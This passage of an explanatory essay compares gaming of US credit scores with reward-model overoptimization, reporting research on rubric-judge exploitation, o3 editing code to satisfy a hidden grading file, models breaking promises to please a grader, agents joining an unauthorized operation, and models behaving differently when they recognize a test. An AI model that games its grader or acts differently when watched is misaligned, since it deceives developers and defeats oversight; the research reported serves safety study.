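Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about better models. Their model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The two findings may be compatible, since a better model could extract more information from a thin file without making it as informative as a thick one. Thin files are also the easiest to inflate with a rented account.

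### The same score, a different default rate

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone's score rose by 20 points with no change in their risk, AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a cutoff of 620 would start approving people who used to score 600. Scores are *calibrated* if people with a given score default as often as the lender expects. If 100 points stand for a fivefold change in the odds, as in the earlier example, the 20-point rise would increase the odds of default at any given score by 38 percent.

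Calibration worsened far more than ranking during the mortgage boom. Among the subprime loans that Rajan and colleagues studied, the default rate almost tripled between 2003 and 2006 while average scores barely moved, though falling house prices caused part of the rise. Albanesi and Vamossy also cite evidence that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores during the crisis.

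The Milliman data show smaller changes among the safer loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought:

| Year of loan | Average Classic FICO score | Ever 90 days behind by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 756 | 3.3% |
| 2018 | 747 | 6.0% |
| 2019 | 760 | 5.5% |
| 2020 | 763 | 1.8% |
| 2021 | 756 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 749 | 2.5% |

The 2019 loans defaulted more often than the 2013 loans, even though they had a higher average score and six fewer years in which to default. The main reason is probably the pandemic, which began within months of many of the 2019 loans. Glowacki and colleagues say that many of the defaults in 2020 and 2021 would likely not have happened without the pandemic.

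The average American's credit score rose by about ten points between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic. Government payments and lower spending helped many people pay down their credit cards, which reduced their risk for a while. But Congress also told lenders to keep reporting borrowers as up to date if they had been on time before agreeing to postpone payments, so some people's scores stayed high even though they couldn't pay their bills.

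If this had inflated scores, loans made soon afterwards should have defaulted more often than their scores implied. The 2022 loans fit that pattern. Their average score was 7 points lower than that of the 2021 loans. In these data, a 20-point drop goes with roughly 30 percent more defaults, so a 7-point drop should have raised the default rate from 1.6 to about 1.8 percent. The actual rate was 2.5 percent, even though these borrowers had had a year less to fall behind.

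Another explanation is that many people who borrowed in 2021 were refinancing to lower their payments, while interest rates rose steeply in 2022. Yearly averages can't separate these effects from that of inflated scores. A better test would compare borrowers who postponed payments in 2020 with borrowers who didn't, matched by score and type of loan.

A lender can correct poor calibration by raising its cutoff or its prices, but it first has to wait for enough borrowers to default. Until then, it keeps lending on the old terms.

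### A repair that took twenty years to reach mortgages

Fixing a credit score doesn't help a lender that keeps using the old version. Fair Isaac included its filter for rented accounts in FICO 08, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued to require the older Classic FICO. Someone who rented a place on a stranger's card in 2025 could still apply for a mortgage with a score that lacked the filter. For years, lenders also couldn't use newer scores that include balance histories for loans they sold to the two companies.

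Switching scores is slow because many prices depend on the score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that vary with the score. Mortgage insurers must hold assets in amounts that depend on the borrower's score, and Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) had to set new amounts for VantageScore loans. A company needs to know how often people with each value of the new score have defaulted to set such prices sensibly.

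In 2018 Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to set up a process for approving newer scores. According to its policy page on credit scores (2026), the agency approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022 and said lenders would have to supply both with every loan, where available. It first planned to impose this requirement in early 2024, then in late 2025 (HousingWire, *2025 Housing Market Forecast*). In January 2025 it dropped the date altogether, according to the policy page.

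That July the agency changed the plan so that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, instead of supplying both new scores. A pilot began in May 2026 with about 50 lenders. The Mortgage Reports says lenders used VantageScore 4.0 on more than 9 percent of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitized from May to August. In September the agency opened the choice to all approved lenders. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of conventional applications in its underwriting software that month included a VantageScore.

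FICO 10T will take longer. On 24 November 2026 the FHFA announced a pilot for December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028. Classic FICO would then be retired (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). These dates are targets that could change (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many borrowers with small down payments, will accept both newer scores from January 2027.

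In December 2026, a lender can still sell Fannie Mae a loan using Classic FICO. If the schedule holds, lenders will stop using that score for these mortgages twenty years after Fair Isaac announced its filter.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Letting lenders choose which score to use creates a new way to raise a borrower's score without changing the borrower's risk. Suppose two scores each equal the borrower's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that picks the higher score gets the average of the two plus half the gap between them.

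The average of the two scores is right on average, so any inflation comes from the gap. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28 points. For a normal variable centred on zero, the average size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which makes the average gap about 22.6 points. Taking the higher score therefore inflates the result by

½ × 20√2 × √(2/π) = 20 / √π ≈ 11.3 points

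on average. Both scores are accurate on average, and nobody has altered a credit file. With three such scores, taking the highest would add about 17 points. Real scores use the same credit files, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, taking the higher of two scores would add 8 points instead of 11.3.

The higher score would rank people better than either score alone because it draws on both, which reduces the standard deviation of its error from 20 points to about 16.5. Averaging the two scores would reduce it further, to about 14, without inflating the result. But the improvement in ranking assumes that every lender checks both scores. If only some do, a 700 from a lender that picked the higher score means more risk than a 700 from a lender that bought just one.

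Glowacki and colleagues calculated that if lenders had used the higher of the two scores for every loan in the data, the average score would have been 775, compared with 765 for VantageScore 4.0 and 755 for Classic FICO. The table gives the share of loans that defaulted in some of the score ranges.

| Score | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
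| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 760–779 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 780–850 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All loans | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Default rates rise by about 30 percent in most ranges compared with Classic FICO, though the loans and the total number of defaults are the same. Of the 3 million loans with a Classic FICO score from 680 to 699, about 1.8 million safer ones, with a default rate of 5.5 percent, would move to a higher range. About 600,000 loans with a default rate of 9.3 percent would move up into the range from lower ones.

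Under current fees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would collect less money for the same risk. The white paper cites an AEI estimate that fee income would fall by 10 to 13 percent if lenders always had both scores and used the higher one. That assumption is plausible because the credit bureaus announced that they would include a free VantageScore when a lender bought a FICO score. The estimate leaves out people who would get a mortgage only because of the new score.

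VantageScore's *Milliman Misleads* objects that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't have to use the Classic FICO fee table for VantageScore loans. This is a fair point. A 30 percent rise in defaults is about what we would expect from adding 20 points to everyone's score, so higher fees at each score could recover most of the lost income.

Even if each score had its own accurate fee table, taking the higher score would still inflate the result, as it does in the example with 20-point errors, where both scores are accurate on average. The fees therefore have to allow for the lender's choice. Lenders that buy only one score would then pay too much, which would give them a reason to buy both. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their fees for the two scores on 30 September 2026. If a 700 now carries the same fee under either score, lenders still gain by submitting the higher number.

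Supporters of letting lenders choose between scores argue that competition will help borrowers. FICO's fee rose from about $0.60 in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, according to National Mortgage News, and lenders had no alternative for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Mortgage Bankers Association and the Community Home Lenders of America welcomed the plan for two competing modern scores. VantageScore says that five million more borrowers would probably qualify for mortgages with its score. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, told Mortgage Professional America that some borrowers have a higher VantageScore than FICO score, for example 708 instead of 642, and that the difference can save them thousands of dollars.

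Some of those borrowers probably deserve the lower price. In the Milliman data, people with a Classic FICO score from 680 to 699 but a VantageScore of 780 or more defaulted 3.3 percent of the time. The rate was 7.1 percent for everyone in that Classic FICO range and 1.4 percent for everyone with a VantageScore that high. Each score had information that the other lacked, and the right price for these borrowers was between the prices the two scores implied.

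The agency's 2022 plan would have used that information by requiring two scores for every loan. Lenders would have had to pay for both, but they couldn't have hidden the lower one. Under the current plan, lenders will still be able to choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 after Classic FICO retires. Competition could also tempt the two companies to score borrowers generously, since lenders decide which score to use and often benefit from a higher one. There is no clear evidence that either company has done this.

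FICO and VantageScore still disagree about which of their newer scores is more accurate. Glowacki and Huff (2026), in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, found that FICO 10T predicted better on all three measures they used. FICO commissioned that study from Milliman, and VantageScore complains that it left out the pandemic, a period in which VantageScore says its own model did best. Outsiders can now check these claims on mortgages, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published FICO 10T scores in July 2026 for loans they acquired between 2013 and 2025.

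### The exploits in December 2026

Low-documentation mortgages are the only exploit on this list that has almost disappeared. They declined because new rules made lenders check borrowers' incomes, not because the score improved.

| Exploit | Response | Side effect | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting accurate records hidden | Stricter rules for complaints; a TransUnion score that uses the hidden records | Real errors are harder to complain about, and victims of identity theft may get lower credit limits | Complaints reached 5.8 million in 2025; the first full count under the new rules is due in 2027 |
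| Approving mortgages on the score while ignoring other risks | Proof of income; a 5 percent stake for companies that securitize loans | Self-employed people find it harder to qualify | Low-documentation lending has almost ended, but regulators have loosened checks on house values |
| Timing card payments | Scores that use balance histories | People who really pay off debt may wait longer for a higher score | Still works on Classic FICO, which mortgage lenders can use until at least 2028 if the schedule holds |
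| Renting a stranger's account history | A filter in FICO 08; legal action against sellers | Genuine authorized users gain fewer points | Still for sale, and Classic FICO lacks the filter |
| Inventing a borrower | Electronic checks against Social Security records | Typing errors and name changes can delay honest applicants | TransUnion's estimate of the credit available to false identities fell from $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $2.4 billion in June 2026 |
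| Opening accounts or adding bills mainly to raise a score | Burke and colleagues propose labelling credit-builder loans separately | Unknown | Still legal and on sale, with little evidence on how well the added records predict default |
| Keeping buy-now-pay-later debts out of the file | Reporting by Affirm; FICO scores that count these loans | Older formulas may penalize people who repay on time | Reporting is still voluntary |
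| Submitting the higher of two mortgage scores | New fee tables for VantageScore loans | Fees that allow for the choice would overcharge lenders that buy only one score | Open to all approved lenders since September 2026 |

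## How reward models and evaluators fail under optimization, 2022 to 2026

A mortgage lender that submits the higher of two credit scores has only two numbers to choose from. An AI developer can optimize a score much harder, by having a policy write thousands of answers to one question and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest, or by training the policy until most of its answers score that well. Since 2022, researchers have measured how this optimization affects answer quality. Quality usually improves at first, but in many experiments it then levels off or falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

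### The training loop

Training a reward model starts with comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the reward model's score. An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73 percent of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

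The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The further the policy moves from where it started, the less its answers resemble the ones people compared, and the less reliable the reward model becomes. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away, so that the policy maximizes

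average reward − λ × KL.

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the policy has changed. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of ln(new probability / old probability). If the starting policy gave eight answers with equal probability and the new policy always gives the same one, KL is ln 8, or about 2.1.

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A as 1 and B as 0. With λ = 1, the best policy gives A 73 percent of the time. With λ = 0.5 it gives A 88 percent of the time, and with no penalty it always gives A. This shift toward A improves the policy if A is the better answer, but harms it if the reward model has ranked the two wrongly.

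*Best-of-n selection* applies optimization pressure without any training. The developer samples *n* answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality at every stage of training would have taken a huge number of human judgments. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

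If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

*d*(*a* − *b* × *d*) for best-of-*n* selection and

*d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *a* reflects how quickly optimization improves results at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the damage builds up. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gain for best-of-*n* is *d* − 0.2*d*², which peaks where 1 − 0.4*d* = 0, at *d* = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25, so ln *n* is about 7.25 and *n* is about 1,400.

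| Answers sampled | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring 72 percent of the maximum gain. The gain disappears at *d* = 5, but reaching that point would take 200 billion answers, more than any developer would sample. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. With the same constants, its formula would peak at *d* = e⁴, or about 55, but Gao and colleagues fitted separate constants for each method, so the two peaks aren't comparable. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement.

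The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected true score of 4. More optimization would therefore keep raising the expected true score, though only half as much as the proxy score.

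Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy didn't make it worse, as the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

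Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

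### More comparisons, slowly rising returns

How far you can safely optimize against a reward model depends on how much it has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

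Their theory says that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL. Raising *K* helps only until it reaches about ln *M*. After that, the developer needs more comparisons, and the logarithm makes those expensive. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √ln *M* only from 2.5 to 3.6.

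The measured peaks fitted this curve closely. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy, so the exact formula may not carry over to commercial training. The finding that data limits useful optimization seems more likely to.

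### Tests, rubrics and model judges

A program can often check results in mathematics and code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. A test is harder to game than a reward model, but it is still a proxy, since code can pass a test without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this kind of gaming *reward hacking*.

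Programs can rarely check answers to questions about medicine or writing. For these questions, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how many of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three outside judges.

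| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the outside judges on 83 percent of medical criteria. By the end of training, most of the new credits it gave were wrong according to the outside judges. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a policy trained to score well with it.

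The outside judges are also models, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also supports the result. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

The mistakes were mostly ordinary. In 36 percent of them, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the rest, it accepted a loosely related point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, and the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

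*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. After one long training run, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41 percent of prompts, so on those prompts the scores no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists judges' preferences for such "self-certification", wordiness and flattery as biases that enter the reward directly.

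### Whether the gains hold on other measures

Even a perfect judge wouldn't make up for a rubric that left out something important. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, rubric-based evaluation favoured the trained policy, but frontier models that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

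*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a similar reversal in medical advice. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics. Its "coverage", the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its "appropriateness", the score on criteria written by practising doctors, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, were never used in training. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained policy produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

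The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that omits the referral but meets the other nine scores 90 percent, while a short answer that makes the referral and meets four others scores 50 percent. The policy can therefore score well by meeting easier criteria, without learning the difficult referral decision.

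This incentive was visible before any training. In edited versions of the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Other explanations had less support. Cutting the answers' length by 42 percent didn't restore appropriateness. Training on example answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, improved the policy. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning, which fits the 2022 finding that the penalty works like early stopping.

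The damage didn't occur everywhere. The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, and asked two judges to compare each policy with the untrained model without a rubric.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

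For writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the rubric, though two model judges can favor the same style. For science, the judges disagreed almost completely, so at least one must measure quality poorly. Exams with fixed answers help show whether the policies improved. The science policy's score rose from 41.1 to 44.7 percent on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, so some of its gain was probably real. The medical policy's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 percent on MedQA, a medical exam.

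A rubric's total score can also hide declines in some of the qualities it measures. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into aspects of quality and found that some aspects got steadily worse as the total score rose. Policies favoured the aspects with the most criteria.

### Repairs to the reward

To address this, the medical researchers grouped the criteria. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the referral in the ten-point example belonged to a group of five, an answer that omitted it would lose half the reward instead of a tenth. Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model's cautious answers omitted most of the items in the detailed rubrics.

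Other repairs try to make a fixed weakness harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It measures success by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. A growing gap between the two is better evidence of reward hacking than a large one, because a training judge that scores every answer 5 points too high would add the same 5 points to the gap throughout training. That constant error couldn't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rose.

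The OPD researchers instead changed the judge's instructions, requiring it to quote the text that met each criterion and ignore claims of correctness. Average scores fell when the judge regraded the same answers, which suggests that some of the original reward had been unearned.

*RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to find and repair defects in rubrics before training. This takes fewer resources than discovering a defect after the policy has learned to exploit it. But Mahmoud and colleagues point to evidence that rubrics written in advance can miss failures that appear only as the policy changes.

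Developers can deal with that by refreshing the reward model, which means collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by an extra

*b* × *d* × ln *k*.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, a policy that moved a distance of 10 against a single reward model would gain 5.4. Using four reward models in turn would raise the gain to 8.2. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Using several reward models also wouldn't correct ordinary random error, which reduces *a*, or help when the people making the comparisons are fooled.

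### When the policy learns about its grader

Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Recent models can reason explicitly about how someone will grade their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of OpenAI's o3. The model found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked for it.

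The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know how much such beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. A policy that tries to please the grader acts like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

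In a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. In a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. OpenAI had given neither version any safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

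Højmark and colleagues also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after it learned to reward hack, or cheat on tests. Its average shift in behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Training on open reward hacking may also make models misbehave more on unrelated prompts. As evidence, Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which examined reward hacking in the company's production training environments. One of the study's mitigations was *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns the hack, but has less reason to learn to defy its developers. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because inoculated models can still generalize in unwanted ways.

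*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports both findings in separate experiments. Misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers intend, increased when models began to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Reward hackers trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to teach a model, through invented documents, that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that belief, even under hostile questioning, but didn't get the same protection.

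Evaluations outside training can face the same problem. When agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an unauthorized operation in July 2026, their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by one of its investigators, Greenblatt (2026).

### Models that recognize a test

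An evaluation is less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

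A model can consider that it might be in a test and then carry on as normal, so the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often its behaviour changed. For a narrower measure, Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then rates whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the company's safety audits, in which the judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

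A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited weak scoring on an ordinary programming benchmark, so its good behaviour on the labelled task didn't carry over.

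Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

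Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts and found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line both announced a benchmark and named what it measured. Repeating that experiment with a line that only announced a benchmark would help separate the two effects.

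## Which lessons carry over to reward models and evaluators

An AI model can adjust its behavior to fit its prediction of what a scorer measures, much as a borrower can after reading about credit utilization. A lender can only refuse that borrower, charge more or change its formula, but an AI developer can retrain the model. Most of the other differences make the developer's job harder, and they determine which lessons from credit scoring carry over.

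### How the two contests differ

| | Credit scoring in the United States | AI training and evaluation | Whose job is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Often money, effort or legal risk | A little computing time | Credit scorer's |
| Number and speed of attempts | About one a month per borrower | Thousands of answers in one training run | Credit scorer's |
| Access to the score | Borrowers see their scores and the main reasons, but not the formula | Training feeds the score of every answer back into the policy | Credit scorer's |
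| True outcomes | Defaults within about two years, but only for people who got a loan | Immediate for some code and mathematics, but perhaps never for advice or writing | Depends on the task |
| Legal penalties | Lying on an identity-theft report is a crime | None for the policy | Credit scorer's |
| Power over the scored party | The scorer can't change the borrower | The developer can retrain the policy, restore an earlier version or stop | AI developer's |

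Developers have an advantage over lenders that the row on outcomes doesn't show. They can ask people to judge the answers that a reward model rejected, whereas a lender can't observe how the loans it never made would have turned out.

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer's own learning algorithm trains the policy to exploit the reward model's errors, whereas nobody trains borrowers to exploit a scorecard.

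### Writers who have made the comparison

Hardt and colleagues mention credit scoring as a field where formulas are kept secret for fear of gaming. They consider secrecy a weak defence because outsiders can often work out a formula from its decisions. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study what happens when a scorer fits its formula to honest data and people then alter their data at a known cost.

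Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economics of incentives to reward models. They compare the cycle of finding and patching reward hacks to regulatory arbitrage, in which financial firms respond to a new rule by moving their business to wherever the rule doesn't reach. In their model, each quality of an answer has an index,

*D* = λ × (*r* / *w*) + (1 − λ),

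where *w* is how much the developer cares about the quality, *r* is how much the reward model rewards it, and λ (here between 0 and 1) is how far the score, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the policy.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a developer cares equally about accuracy, pleasantness and safety, so *w* is 1 for each. The reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and pleasantness 1.4, and doesn't measure safety. The indexes are then 0.8 for accuracy, 1.2 for pleasantness and 0.5 for safety. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 27 percent of its effort into accuracy, 62 percent into pleasantness and 11 percent into safety, when the developer would want a third in each.

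Wang and Huang argue that AI is unusual because developers can calculate *r* from the reward model and so predict the distortion in advance. But a credit scorer also knows the points it assigns. Neither the developer nor the credit scorer knows how easily people or policies can fake each quality, which the researchers in Kenya had to measure. Wang and Huang's ranking of distortions assumes that every quality takes the same effort to produce.

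### Reward what is hard to fake

Payment history is harder to game than utilization because the easiest way to look punctual is to pay on time. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) works out when relying on such measures succeeds completely. In its example, a bank sees an applicant's income, which may affect repayment, and education, which may only be associated with repayment.

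Suppose everyone who earns $50,000 or more repays and everyone who earns less than $30,000 defaults. In between, repayment depends on circumstances that the bank can't see. If the bank lends only to people who earn at least $50,000, people in the uncertain range have a reason to raise their incomes to that level, and those who do will repay. The bank makes no mistakes with this rule, even if people become willing to put more effort into getting a loan. If the bank instead based its loans on education, some people would get a certificate to qualify and still default.

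The proof assumes that everyone in the uncertain range can reach the cutoff. It also assumes that people who report a higher income really earn it, which was often untrue of borrowers with low-documentation mortgages.

An AI developer can follow the same advice by running a program instead of trusting the policy's description of it. But effort protects the score much less here, because a language model needs about as much computing to write a false sentence as a true one, whereas a borrower may have to work for months to get a pay rise. An answer is hard to fake only if the grader can check it, so rewarding a deeper quality won't help when the grader can't tell whether the answer has it.

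### Keep the records

TransUnion had kept the records it hid from lenders, so it could measure how people with suppressed debts later repaid. A developer can likewise keep every prompt, answer and score, along with each version of the policy and the grader. When someone discovers a new trick, the developer can search old answers for it and grade them again, without waiting two years for defaults.

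Borrowers can normally affect a bureau's files only through a dispute or a lender's report, but an AI agent may work on the same computer that stores its test results, as o3 did when it found a grading file in its workspace. Those results are therefore reliable only if a separate system writes them and the agent can't edit them. Training can also make a policy's written reasoning unreliable as a record. If the developer rewards reasoning that looks honest, the policy may learn to leave out the parts that would reveal cheating.

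### Let someone correct the grader

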